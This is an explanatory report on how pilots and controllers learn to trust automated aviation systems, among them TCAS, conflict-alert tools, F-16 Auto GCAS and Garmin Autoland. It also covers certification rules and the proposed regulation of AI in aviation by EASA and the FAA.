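When both aircraft carry TCAS and both need to maneuver, the two units coordinate their commands so that one crew climbs and the other descends. This happened in 172 of the 1,084 encounters in the European data. A crew cannot tell from its own advisory whether the other crew has received one.

Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 20 seconds from meeting. TCAS commands the first to climb and the second to descend. Each crew needs five seconds to react, which leaves 15 seconds to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Ignoring the time it takes to build up vertical speed, each aircraft can move 375 feet. The first crew complies, and its aircraft climbs 375 feet.

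| What the second crew does | Vertical distance when they meet |
|---|---|
| Descends as commanded | 750 feet |
| Stays level | 375 feet |
| Climbs on its own judgment | 0 feet |

A climb might have been a good choice for the second crew if the first had held its altitude. It is dangerous only because the first crew is obeying its own command. A similar conflict occurred at Überlingen, where one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

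On June 10, 2011, a Germanwings Airbus A319 and a Hahn Air business jet nearly collided over Switzerland after a controller's error put them on conflicting tracks. The Hahn Air crew received an advisory to climb but followed a clearance to descend that the controller issued while the advisory was in force. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart with 50 feet between them vertically, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Investigators could not explain why the experienced Hahn Air crew followed the clearance instead of the advisory.

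Five months later, two Boeing 757s received coordinated advisories in clear weather. The Finnair pilots received a climb command but relied on their eyes and continued to descend. They later reported that they had kept the other aircraft in sight throughout. The Thomas Cook crew responded correctly to its first advisory, but because the Finnair aircraft was still descending, TCAS reversed that advisory to a climb. The crew then had to respond at short notice without knowing why the advisory had changed.

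Crews can reduce unnecessary advisories by climbing or descending more slowly near the cleared level. The controllers' association asks its members not to tell pilots to hold a high vertical speed all the way to that level unless necessary. Reducing unnecessary advisories protects trust in the advisories better than leaving pilots to work out which ones to ignore.

### When TCAS cannot speak up

Crews also rely on TCAS when it gives no alerts, and sometimes they should not. Michalski and Drozdowski checked 122,068 airline flights over 14 days. On 696 of them (0.6%), TCAS spent at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet in the mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories. Crews rarely have a good reason to select this mode at that height. On another 1,715 flights (1.4%), TCAS was not operating.

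They believe that in most of the 696 cases the crew had selected the wrong mode, though some aircraft reported that mode for days, which suggests a technical fault. Either way, the problem is easy to miss because nearby traffic still appears on the display and the system seems to be working normally. A pilot who receives no advisory on such a flight cannot assume that none was needed.

### How controllers learn a tool's weak spots

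Controllers have more freedom than pilots to dismiss automated warnings, but they need skill to judge which ones to dismiss. A warning from a medium-term conflict tool leaves minutes to check the traffic, and no second controller is automatically carrying out the opposite half of a paired command.

For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield observed controllers in two UK operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators and held discussions averaging about an hour with 12 controllers. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts". These could overload a controller, who had to "get good at weeding out" the false ones. Another controller thought 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" but was careful in situations where the tool had caught them out before.

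The two estimates need not conflict, even if both controllers meant the same tool. As with the FAA's conflict probe, many of the warnings can be false while the tool is right about most pairs of aircraft. The second controller's trust also sounds well calibrated, since it was almost complete in most situations and much lower in a few that the controller could recognize. Procter and Rouncefield call these differences "trust contours".

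Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe what controllers use to find them:

- They remember unusual cases in which the tool misled them or a colleague.
- They know roughly how the tool works, so they can predict some of its errors.
- They compare its output with their other tools when they are in doubt.
- Their training tells them never to base a decision on tools alone.

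Suppose a controller wants to clear an aircraft to climb, and the conflict tool warns about two others. The tool bases its predictions on the clearances that controllers have entered. The first of the two aircraft has just received a new heading that the controller has not yet entered, so the warning about it is out of date. The controller finds no such reason to doubt the second warning, checks the radar display, and sees that the second aircraft is converging with the one waiting to climb. The controller enters the new heading, waits for the second aircraft to pass, and then issues the climb clearance. A controller who knew only that half of the tool's warnings are false would have no reason to treat the two differently.

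Much of this knowledge comes from other people. UK controllers work in "watches", groups that share a shift pattern, and they pass on tips about levels, shortcuts and when a tool is unreliable. One controller said that different watches use the same equipment in different ways. These tips help newcomers learn quickly from local experience, but a watch could also pass on a mistaken belief about a tool, and its members would have little reason to question it.

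Controllers adjust their trust in colleagues in a similar way. They leave more of the arrangements for handing over an aircraft unspoken when they work with someone experienced whose style they know. With a newly qualified colleague, they are more formal and state their intentions explicitly, relying on the training system to guarantee a basic level of skill. A software tool gives a controller fewer of these cues. It may behave differently after an update but look the same, so the controller's earlier sense of when to trust it may be wrong.

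Observation can reveal practices that experiments tend to leave out, such as sharing tips with colleagues and checking one tool against another. It is much weaker evidence that controllers' filtering of warnings works. Procter and Rouncefield did not count how many warnings controllers dismissed or how many of those turned out to be true. A controller who dismisses a warning of a real conflict and later solves the conflict through routine scanning may never realize that the warning was right. The accounts in their study fit the finding by Wickens and colleagues that US controllers had often acted before a short-term alert sounded, but that finding concerned a different kind of alert.

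For a stronger test, researchers could use recordings to list every warning that controllers dismissed, work out what would have happened without further instructions, and see whether the dismissed warnings were false more often than the ones controllers acted on. If they were not, controllers' confidence in their ability to recognize false warnings would be misplaced.

### The FAA's new planning software

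UK controllers came to know these tools through long use, while FAA staff are only beginning to do so with a much larger system. In June 2026 the agency chose Air Space Intelligence to supply two systems, FMDS and SMART, under a 12-year contract. The systems are meant to help the agency manage traffic flow before delays form, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software*. The company promised "an entire new central nervous system" for US airspace, according to Pawlyk (2026) in *DOT awards AI contract for air traffic control modernization*.

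Rose's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) puts the cost of the effort at $875 million and reports criticism that it will not solve bigger problems with air traffic control. The FAA planned to introduce the tool first around Washington, DC, according to TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive*.

Managing traffic flow is a different job from keeping two aircraft apart. Planners estimate whether too many flights will reach an airport or sector at the same time, then delay or reroute some of them. Software for this work would therefore naturally propose departure times or routes, and a bad proposal usually wastes time and fuel long before it threatens safety. Ryan's description of systems that help the agency implies that its staff still make the decisions. Their actual authority will depend on whether they have the time and information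 to reject a plan, and on how often they do.

Public concern about AI was high enough that the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, went on national radio on October 1 to explain how the software works, in an interview that Rose also reported. His explanation may help people understand the tool, but it is not evidence of how planners use it. The system was introduced in the autumn of 2026, so its record is too short to show whether planners have learned when to trust it.

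Collecting that evidence will be harder than it was for TCAS, because when a plan works, the delay it was meant to prevent never happens. Suppose the software predicts that a sector will be overloaded at 5 p.m. and recommends holding 20 flights on the ground for 15 minutes. The planners agree, and the sector copes easily. The forecast may have been right, or the sector might have coped without the hold and the 20 flights waited for nothing. Studying only the days when planners rejected the advice would not show which, because they would tend to reject the forecasts that already looked wrong. The FAA could learn more by also running the software on some traffic without showing anyone its recommendations, and comparing its forecasts with what happens.

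## Experience with systems that take control

TCAS chooses a maneuver, but the crew usually has to fly it, and many crews fly it late, weakly or not at all. A few other systems take control of the aircraft without anyone's approval.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, so Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control and steers the aircraft away from the ground. It entered service in late 2014.

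The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It does nothing while the path clears the ground by a set margin. When the margin is about to disappear, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g), and then returns control to the pilot.

The designers of the Air Force's collision avoidance system followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that pilots can switch the system off. Pilots would soon do so if it kept interrupting them, and it would then protect nobody, which is a good reason to rank not impeding the pilot above avoiding collisions.

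To find out how long the system should wait, test pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that, as a result, the system acts when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid hitting the ground.

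Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 500 knots, so it loses about 420 feet of height every second. The height it loses in a 5-g pull-up is roughly

*v*² × (1 − cos 30°) / (4 × *g*),

where *v* is its speed and *g* the acceleration of gravity. The figure is 4 because one of the five g's only supports the aircraft's weight. This comes to about 740 feet, ignoring the time needed to roll level and build up the pull. Starting 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment means starting about 1,370 feet above the ground. A warning that gave the pilot five seconds to react, as TCAS does, would have to sound at about 2,850 feet, where a pilot diving at a target may still have every intention of pulling up. Automatic action can therefore wait longer than a warning can, and cause fewer nuisance activations.

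When the system detects a possible collision, it warns the pilot with two arrowheads, called chevrons, at the left and right of the head-up display. They move toward each other and meet as the automatic pull-up begins. Some of the test pilots Koltai and colleagues interviewed liked being able to pull up before the system did. Others feared that pilots would use the chevrons to gauge how low they could fly, and the test community argued over whether the display should be on by default.

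Pilots also wanted final authority over the aircraft. An account from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, describes an earlier test version that pilots could override at any time. The test team found that a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet. The team then locked pilots out of roll and yaw during a recovery, but let them pull up harder or switch the system off with a paddle on the control stick. The version in service also has an override.

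### Trusting a system that almost never acts

A pilot can fly for years without experiencing an Auto GCAS recovery. Flights without a recovery are good evidence that the system will not interfere, but no evidence that it would work in an emergency, because a system that had failed undetected would not activate either.

Test pilots are an exception, since their job is to make the system act. Koltai and colleagues asked 15 of them about their trust, and 11 drew how it had changed. Most at first trusted the system less than they thought it deserved, and ended only slightly below that level. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because the pilots were comparing their trust with their own opinion of the system's capability. They had also helped to develop the system, which may have made them judge it generously.

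Ordinary F-16 pilots had much less direct experience. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarizes three years of surveys and interviews.

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| Second | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| Third | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high |

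In the third year, about two-thirds of pilots had still not experienced an activation, so other sources must account for much of their trust. Lyons identifies a video of a student pilot's rescue as the turning point. The student lost consciousness in a high-speed maneuver, the system rolled the wings level and began to pull up, and he regained consciousness in time to pull harder. Pilots also trained with a related function that flies a recovery on request, so they could learn what the maneuver felt like without nearly crashing.

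In Lee and See's terms, the video gave pilots information about performance, while the chevrons and the practice recoveries taught them about process. A video alone is a weak basis for trust, because it shows that the system worked once, not how often it works. Stories can also wrongly lower trust. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that the system had failed on an aircraft that crashed, but that aircraft did not have the system.

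The rise in trust probably has more than one cause. Engineers used the results to improve the system during the study, and the number of pilots surveyed fell by almost half, so skeptical pilots may have stopped answering. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found in interviews from the first year that attributing faults to hardware problems helped shape pilots' trust. Blaming the hardware would protect trust in the software even if the hardware was not at fault.

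Pilots could still trust the system too much or choose not to use it. Three of the 15 test pilots said having the system would change the way they flew, and one reported feeling more comfortable flying lower. Others thought it would be useful for their colleagues but believed they were too good to need it themselves. In the first year of the wider study, some units flew with the system switched off.

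### What a count of rescues leaves out

Published totals of the aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 F-16s and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither source gives the date of its count. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that 15 people are alive because of the system, which would fit 12 F-16 pilots and three pilots of single-seat F-22s.

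Lockheed Martin's developers considered only one of those three F-22 cases a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. The disagreement is understandable, because calling something a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. That is easy to judge when a student is unconscious in a dive, but much harder when the pilot is conscious and might have pulled up half a second later.

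Most activations do not appear in these totals. About 26 of the 77 pilots in the third survey had experienced one, roughly twice the number of saves credited to the whole F-16 fleet. Some of these activations may have been saves that nobody confirmed, pilots may have triggered others deliberately in training, and some were probably unnecessary. Lyons reports that concern about a new kind of nuisance activation was growing in the second year and that a fix was on the way in the third. He also notes that activations outside testing were "largely unknown".

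Air Combat Command, the Air Force organization responsible for its fighters, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests represent real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below 0.2%. But tests of recoveries don't show whether a system stays passive when it should. Researchers have to test that on flights that don't need rescuing.

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, tested a NASA system designed with small aircraft in mind. In simulated emergencies, it protected a Cessna 172 about 98.5% of the time. They then ran the software on position data from 8,241 flight segments that real Cessna 172s had flown without hitting the ground. It would have taken control at least once on 34% of the segments, and 6,757 times over 3,377 flight hours, or about twice an hour.

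Many of these activations would have occurred near runways, especially when pilots practiced touching down and taking off again without stopping. A sudden automatic maneuver there could itself cause an accident. Hook and colleagues had already set the software to ignore the runways themselves. In one month's data, this cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819, but many aircraft still triggered the system just outside the ignored area.

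The 34% figure is rough because Hook and colleagues had to estimate each aircraft's bank angle from its recorded movements and had no wind data. Position errors also made some aircraft seem to be beside the runway when they were on it. A few activations were justified, for example when a pilot practiced emergency landings away from an airport. The result applies to one version of one system and does not show that the F-16's system has the same problem.

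A list of rescues doesn't show how often a system interrupts flights that were in no danger. Suppose that this system flew on 100,000 similar flights, ten of which would otherwise have hit the ground. It would save about ten aircraft and interrupt about 34,000 flights. Another system might save the same ten and interrupt only 50 flights.

The number of rescues can rise because flying has become riskier. If pilots fly lower because they expect the system to prevent a crash, it will have more chances to do so. A fair assessment would need to count every rescue, every activation and every ground collision by an equipped aircraft, along with the hours flown.

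### Autoland's first emergency

Auto GCAS takes control for a few seconds, whereas Garmin's emergency Autoland keeps control until the aircraft has stopped on a runway. A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft for too long.

Autoland chooses an airport by weighing factors such as weather, runway length, terrain and fuel. It flies there, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Screens and spoken messages tell the people on board what is happening, in language meant for passengers. A synthetic voice announces the emergency by radio on the international emergency frequency and the airport's own. A pilot can cancel Autoland and take over. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that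 more than 1,700 aircraft have Autoland.

The system made its first emergency landing on December 20, 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the system engaged automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there safely.

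According to the operator's statement, quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots decided to leave the system engaged and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The statement also cites the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems. Because the crew could only leave the whole sequence running or take over completely, their decision is not evidence that they trusted every part of the system.

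Buffalo River had an interest in presenting its pilots' decision well, but a pilot from outside the company gave AIN an account that supports its version. He said he heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of pressure, so at least one of the King Air's pilots was probably conscious and trying to communicate. The FAA said only that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and that the emergency system had been activated, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the NTSB was still deciding whether to investigate.

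The tower controller learned the aircraft's identity, position, runway and expected landing time from the synthetic voice. According to one message, the aircraft was two miles south of the airport but 19 minutes from landing. It was going to fly a wide circle first, but the controller could not ask why landing would take so long, what had gone wrong, or whether anyone on board might take over.

The voice's only statement about the crew, "pilot incapacitation", was wrong. The mistake probably did little harm, because the controller had to clear the runway either way. The controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway "if you can hear me", and held other traffic. The false message could have mattered more if the pilots had taken over and headed for a different airport. An announcement of the trigger, a loss of cabin pressure, would have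 been accurate and given controllers more information.

One successful landing is also very little evidence of reliability. By the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate as low as 5%, so confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from its testing. Garmin described the flight as the first use "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency", which would exclude any activation that a pilot canceled partway through. Such cancellations would help show whether the system starts when it should not.

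### Automatic responses to TCAS

Airbus offers a function designed for a crew that is alert and watching. If the autopilot is engaged when the collision avoidance system (TCAS) issues a resolution advisory, the autopilot flies the commanded climb or descent. If the pilot is flying by hand, the flight director bars show how to follow the command. The crew monitors the vertical speed and can disconnect the autopilot, for instance if a stall warning takes priority.

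Airbus presents this as an answer to the European finding that crews respond incorrectly to more than 40% of advisories. It is well suited to correcting the weak responses in those records, and it makes both aircraft behave more predictably when TCAS has given them opposite commands.

Some TCAS advisories are unnecessary, and having the autopilot fly them does not change that. Airbus has a separate function that makes advisories less likely by levelling the aircraft off more gently when there is traffic nearby. Automatic responses may also leave crews less prepared for an advisory when they are flying by hand, because advisories are rare and the autopilot may have flown any earlier ones.

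### Supervising several aircraft

An Airbus crew monitors one aircraft from on board, while someone supervising uncrewed aircraft may have to watch several and decide which one needs attention.

PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots worked with several uncrewed aircraft, one of them unreliable. The unreliable aircraft caused significantly more mental workload than the reliable ones, but the pilots did not start to distrust the others, so their trust was specific in Lee and See's terms. Joseph Lyons, who also led the Auto GCAS surveys, cautioned that the result needs to be replicated.

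Pilots who trusted the aircraft more also reported less workload. They may have been saving effort sensibly or failing to check aircraft that needed checking. Workload ratings can't distinguish the two, so researchers also need to record when supervisors intervene and whether they are right to do so.

One unreliable aircraft can make it harder to supervise a whole group. Suppose a supervisor has five aircraft, each needing attention 10% of the time, independently of the others. Together they would take up half of the supervisor's time, but two or more would need attention at once about 8% of the time. If one aircraft becomes unreliable and needs attention 40% of the time, that figure rises to about 17%, even though the other four work as well as before.

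In practice, problems often share a cause. A storm or a failed data link can affect every aircraft at once, so a supervisor whose average workload seems manageable may at times face more problems than anyone could handle. The aircraft then have to act safely on their own until the supervisor reaches them.

Supervisors also need the right information in time to use it. The planning aid that Mercado and colleagues tested helped people judge a plan before they accepted it. A supervisor whose aircraft has already begun to maneuver must first notice the maneuver, and may then have only seconds to decide whether to stop it.

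## Design and certification standards

A supervisor who has only seconds to stop a maneuver relies on the designers' judgment, made years earlier, that this would be enough time. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to justify such judgments to a regulator, in a process called certification.

### What the flight deck rules require

The main rule on how crews use their equipment has the number 25.1302 in both Europe and the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in 2007 and the FAA in 2013, and it is binding for new airliner designs. The manufacturer must show that qualified pilots who have trained on the equipment can safely do every task it is meant for. The rule covers:

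- **Information.** Pilots must get what they need for the task in a clear and unambiguous form, and in time to use it. Where safety depends on it, they must also be able to see the effects of their own actions.
- **Behavior.** What the equipment does must be predictable and unambiguous wherever it matters to the flight, and pilots must be able to intervene.
- **Errors.** As far as practicable, the equipment must help pilots manage the mistakes that can reasonably be expected in service.

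The A320 display at Strasbourg would be hard to defend under this rule because the same digits could mean an angle or a rate of descent. The HOLD mode on Asiana 214 is harder to judge, because the autothrottle followed fixed logic that an engineer could call predictable, but the pilot did not predict what it did. Because the rule is about trained pilots, a manufacturer can partly address a confusing mode by explaining it in the manual and covering it in simulator training. The survey by Mauro and colleagues suggests that this is a weak remedy, since many trained pilots could not explain what working automation had done.

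Rule 25.1322, which the FAA rewrote in 2010, ranks alerts by urgency. A warning calls for immediate awareness and immediate action, a caution for immediate awareness and later action, and an advisory alert for awareness and perhaps later action. Unlike a TCAS resolution advisory, an advisory alert need not include a command. Warnings and cautions must reach pilots through at least two senses. Every alert must help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do, even when several occur at once, and must stop when its cause is gone. Designers must also minimize the effects of false and nuisance alerts.

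Alerts stop when the problem does, so pilots learn to take silence to mean the problem is over. This is why the silenced stall warning on Air France 447 was so misleading.

### How manufacturers show that crews can cope

Official guidance on 25.1302 describes several kinds of evidence that a manufacturer can use to show compliance. The manufacturer can point to a similar system that regulators have already approved, describe the design, or analyze it. It can also have pilots try the system on a mock-up or simulator, or run formal tests on equipment built to the final design. Regulators expect more evidence for systems that are new, complex or closely tied to other systems.

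Suppose a manufacturer wants to add a descent mode that slows the aircraft before an altitude limit. Its specialists first list what pilots must do with the mode: select it, check it, notice when it ends and take over. They can use drawings to check that both pilots can read the label, and analysis to find every way the mode can end. But they need pilots to fly it in a simulator, with radio calls and other work to do, to find out whether a busy pilot notices that the mode has ended. If three of 12 pilots miss the change, the designers can alter the label and repeat the trial.

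If all 12 pilots notice it the second time, the true share of pilots who would miss it could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that this share is below 1% would take 299 pilots with no misses. Nobody can run trials of that size for every mode and failure, so certification depends heavily on expert judgment about why pilots make mistakes.

Regulators require any equipment failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which means about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this probability from the failure rates of components, but the guidance on safety assessments treats a similar calculation for pilot error as infeasible. If an evaluation indicates that a crew can deal with a failure without exceptional skill or strength, the analysis may assume that they will.

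This assumption can matter more than anything else in the analysis. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the crew responds correctly. If every crew does, the fault never causes a crash, but if one crew in ten fails to, it destroys an aircraft every ten million hours, which is 100 times the permitted rate.

### Pilot response times after the 737 MAX

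Boeing assumed that pilots would take about four seconds to recognize and counter an unwanted activation of MCAS, the system involved in both 737 MAX crashes. MCAS moved the horizontal tail at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved the tail about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reached its limit of 2.5 degrees per activation in just over nine.

The US House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. This was a good reason to test more pilots, although one slow response does not establish a typical time. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure would set off. It also asked for better methods of checking assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures.

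The FAA approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. The new version compares both angle sensors, activates only once per event, and can't move the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column. These changes make the aircraft much less dependent on pilots reacting quickly, which is safer than relying on a more accurate estimate of their reaction time.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. It also ordered an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make in certification, including those about how pilots respond.

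The law also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after December 2022 unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisory alerts and helped the crew prioritize. The 737 MAX had no such system, because the FAA had accepted that bringing this old design fully up to the 2010 alerting rule would be impractical. When the deadline arrived, Congress exempted two more versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, but required them to have an additional calculated estimate of the wing's angle to the air and a way to silence a false stall warning. It also required later retrofits of both additions to MAX aircraft already flying. Both address problems that the Lion Air 610 crew faced.

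None of these reforms sets the response time that a manufacturer should assume, and no single number could suit every failure. A pilot has to notice the problem, understand it and act, and each step takes longer when the problem is unexpected. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, puts the mental disruption after a startling event at about 20 seconds. Pilots can still act during some of that time, but a trial in which they expect the failure will miss most of the effect. Rather than assume one response time, a manufacturer could show what happens if the crew responds after four, ten or 20 seconds. The exact time matters little if the aircraft is still safe after 20 seconds.

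### EASA's levels for AI

Engineers can normally trace what certified software does back to a written requirement. Much of a machine-learning system's behavior comes from its training data, so engineers cannot tell from the code what it will do in every situation. EASA therefore wants evidence about the data, the system's intended operating limits, and the people who will use it.

The amount of evidence EASA expects depends partly on the system's authority. EASA (2026) describes four broad levels, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a detailed account of the agency's latest draft guidance, explains their subdivisions.

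| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Adds to what the person perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Selects and carries out actions toward the person's goal | Can override at any time |
| 2B | Works with the person toward a shared goal | Can override at any time |
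| 3A | Decides and acts | Steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Has no part |

A conflict warning based on machine learning would probably be Level 1A, and a machine-learning tool that proposed a turn would probably be Level 1B. EASA also considers how much harm a failure could do, which partly answers Kaliardos's objection to tying requirements to levels. But two Level 1B tools whose failures would be equally harmful could still differ greatly in how easy they are to check.

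### What is law and what is still a proposal

Under the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency and human oversight. EASA is working out what this means for aircraft and air traffic control.

Its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, came out on November 10, 2025, and is not yet binding. It covers Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, it excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. The proposal's article on human-centered design calls for explanations that operators can use, a shared understanding of the situation between people and AI, and ways to reassign tasks and manage errors.

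Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that developers may update a learned model only offline, through a controlled process. An update can still outdate what controllers know about a tool's weaknesses, but the operator knows when the update happens and can warn staff.

The NPA is only a general framework. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect it to existing rules. EASA lists the regulations on aircrew, controller licensing and air traffic services among those affected. EASA's summary for a regulators' conference in September 2026 doesn't mention a second proposal or a final decision on the first.

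Regulators can address a particular product before new rules exist by attaching a special condition to its approval, which binds that applicant. EASA's 2024 concept paper on Levels 1 and 2 is only guidance, but the agency can bring its contents into a certification project in a similar way. The UK regulator, the CAA, has consulted on a special condition for machine learning because it considers that the existing rules for small aircraft do not adequately cover it.

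### From a requirement to evidence

According to the concept paper, developers should present explanations in a "clear and unambiguous form", and the user should be able to perceive an explanation correctly, understand it in the context of the task, and use it to carry out the intended action. The guidance on 25.1302 applies the same three tests to ordinary flight deck information.

Suppose a company has built a learned tool that proposes turns to controllers. It recommends turning a flight 15 degrees right and adds, "Crossing traffic at same level, passes seven miles behind." The company could gather evidence for each test as follows:

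1. **Perception.** Controllers use the tool during busy simulated traffic. Researchers check that they read the message correctly and that it doesn't cover anything they need on the radar display.
2. **Understanding.** Researchers pause the simulation and ask which aircraft the message refers to and what would happen without the turn.
3. **Use.** Researchers include some wrong recommendations, for example one based on an outdated clearance. They compare how many the controllers reject with and without the explanation.

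The wording doesn't say how many controllers should take part or how many errors they must catch, so the company would have to settle this with the regulator. It also doesn't clearly require the third test to include wrong recommendations. A company could show that explanations helped controllers carry out good advice quickly, and claim that this was the intended action. Most experiments on explanations for pilots and controllers also leave out wrong recommendations. A regulator who wants explanations to support oversight should insist that tests include them.

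### What the third concept paper adds

On June 3, 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until August 12. As draft guidance, it has even less force than the second issue. According to EASA, the draft adds Level 3, in which the user may be somewhere else or absent altogether. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored facts and rules.

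For Level 3, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and so takes over without having followed events, which is the problem Bainbridge described. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors the first one. This removes inattention, but someone still has to show that the second system will detect the first one's mistakes, and it may not if both were trained on similar data.

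The draft separates explanations for users from the more technical ones that engineers and accident investigators need. The second issue already made this distinction, but it matters more at Level 3B, where nobody is there to read an explanation during the flight.

Under the draft, EASA could also lower the required assurance by one level if an AI system has a "net safety benefit", meaning that it demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This is reasonable in principle, since a strict standard can keep a useful safety system out of service, but the count of F-16 rescues shows that the benefit is hard to measure. The draft also lets developers gather data in "shadow operations", in which the system runs without controlling anything. This would reveal many unnecessary interventions, but not how people change their behavior once they rely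 on the system.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out a strategy and creates no new requirements for manufacturers. The agency plans to use its existing rules for AI except where they prove inadequate. It wants to treat problems in how people interact with automation as human factors issues, unless AI introduces a risk that other automation does not. The FAA would then assess a confusing mode label the same way whether or not the software behind it had learned from data.

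The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Its example of learned AI in aviation is ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Designers used machine learning to develop the risk models for ACAS X, but the pilot still receives a short command to climb or descend.

EASA and the FAA differ most clearly in how they describe the relationship between people and AI. EASA's Level 2B describes a person and an AI system collaborating toward a shared goal. The FAA wants to avoid such language, and says a pilot should understand that AI is "not another human with whom they can reason or negotiate". It argues that treating software as a colleague makes it less clear that the designer is responsible, and leads people to expect the software to fail as a person would. A tired copilot gets slower and makes familiar mistakes, but a learned system may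 work perfectly until it receives data unlike its training data, then fail without warning.

The FAA is right to warn about mental models, but its objection doesn't settle how a system should communicate. A tool that lets pilots reject a proposed airport, add a constraint and ask for another airport is useful, whatever the exchange is called. Designers can build such a tool without giving it a name or a personality.

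The FAA buys and uses air traffic systems as well as regulating them. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) contains advice for the people who research, design and buy these systems for the agency. It focuses on tools that generate alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans, which would include traffic flow management software. Like EASA's concept papers, it is guidance, but the FAA can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

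### Kirwan's 165 requirements

Design teams need more specific guidance than general principles such as "keep the human in charge." Kirwan, who works at EUROCONTROL, turned decades of human factors research into 165 detailed requirements in eight areas, from human-centered design to whether an organization is ready to use the system. The requirements come from HAIKU, a European research project, and have no legal force.

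The project applied them to three prototypes:

- a cockpit assistant that directs a single pilot's attention to the right instruments after a startling event
- a cockpit assistant that helps the crew choose another airport, weighing factors such as fuel, runway length and passengers' connections
- an assistant for a remote control tower that carries out repetitive tasks unless the controller vetoes them

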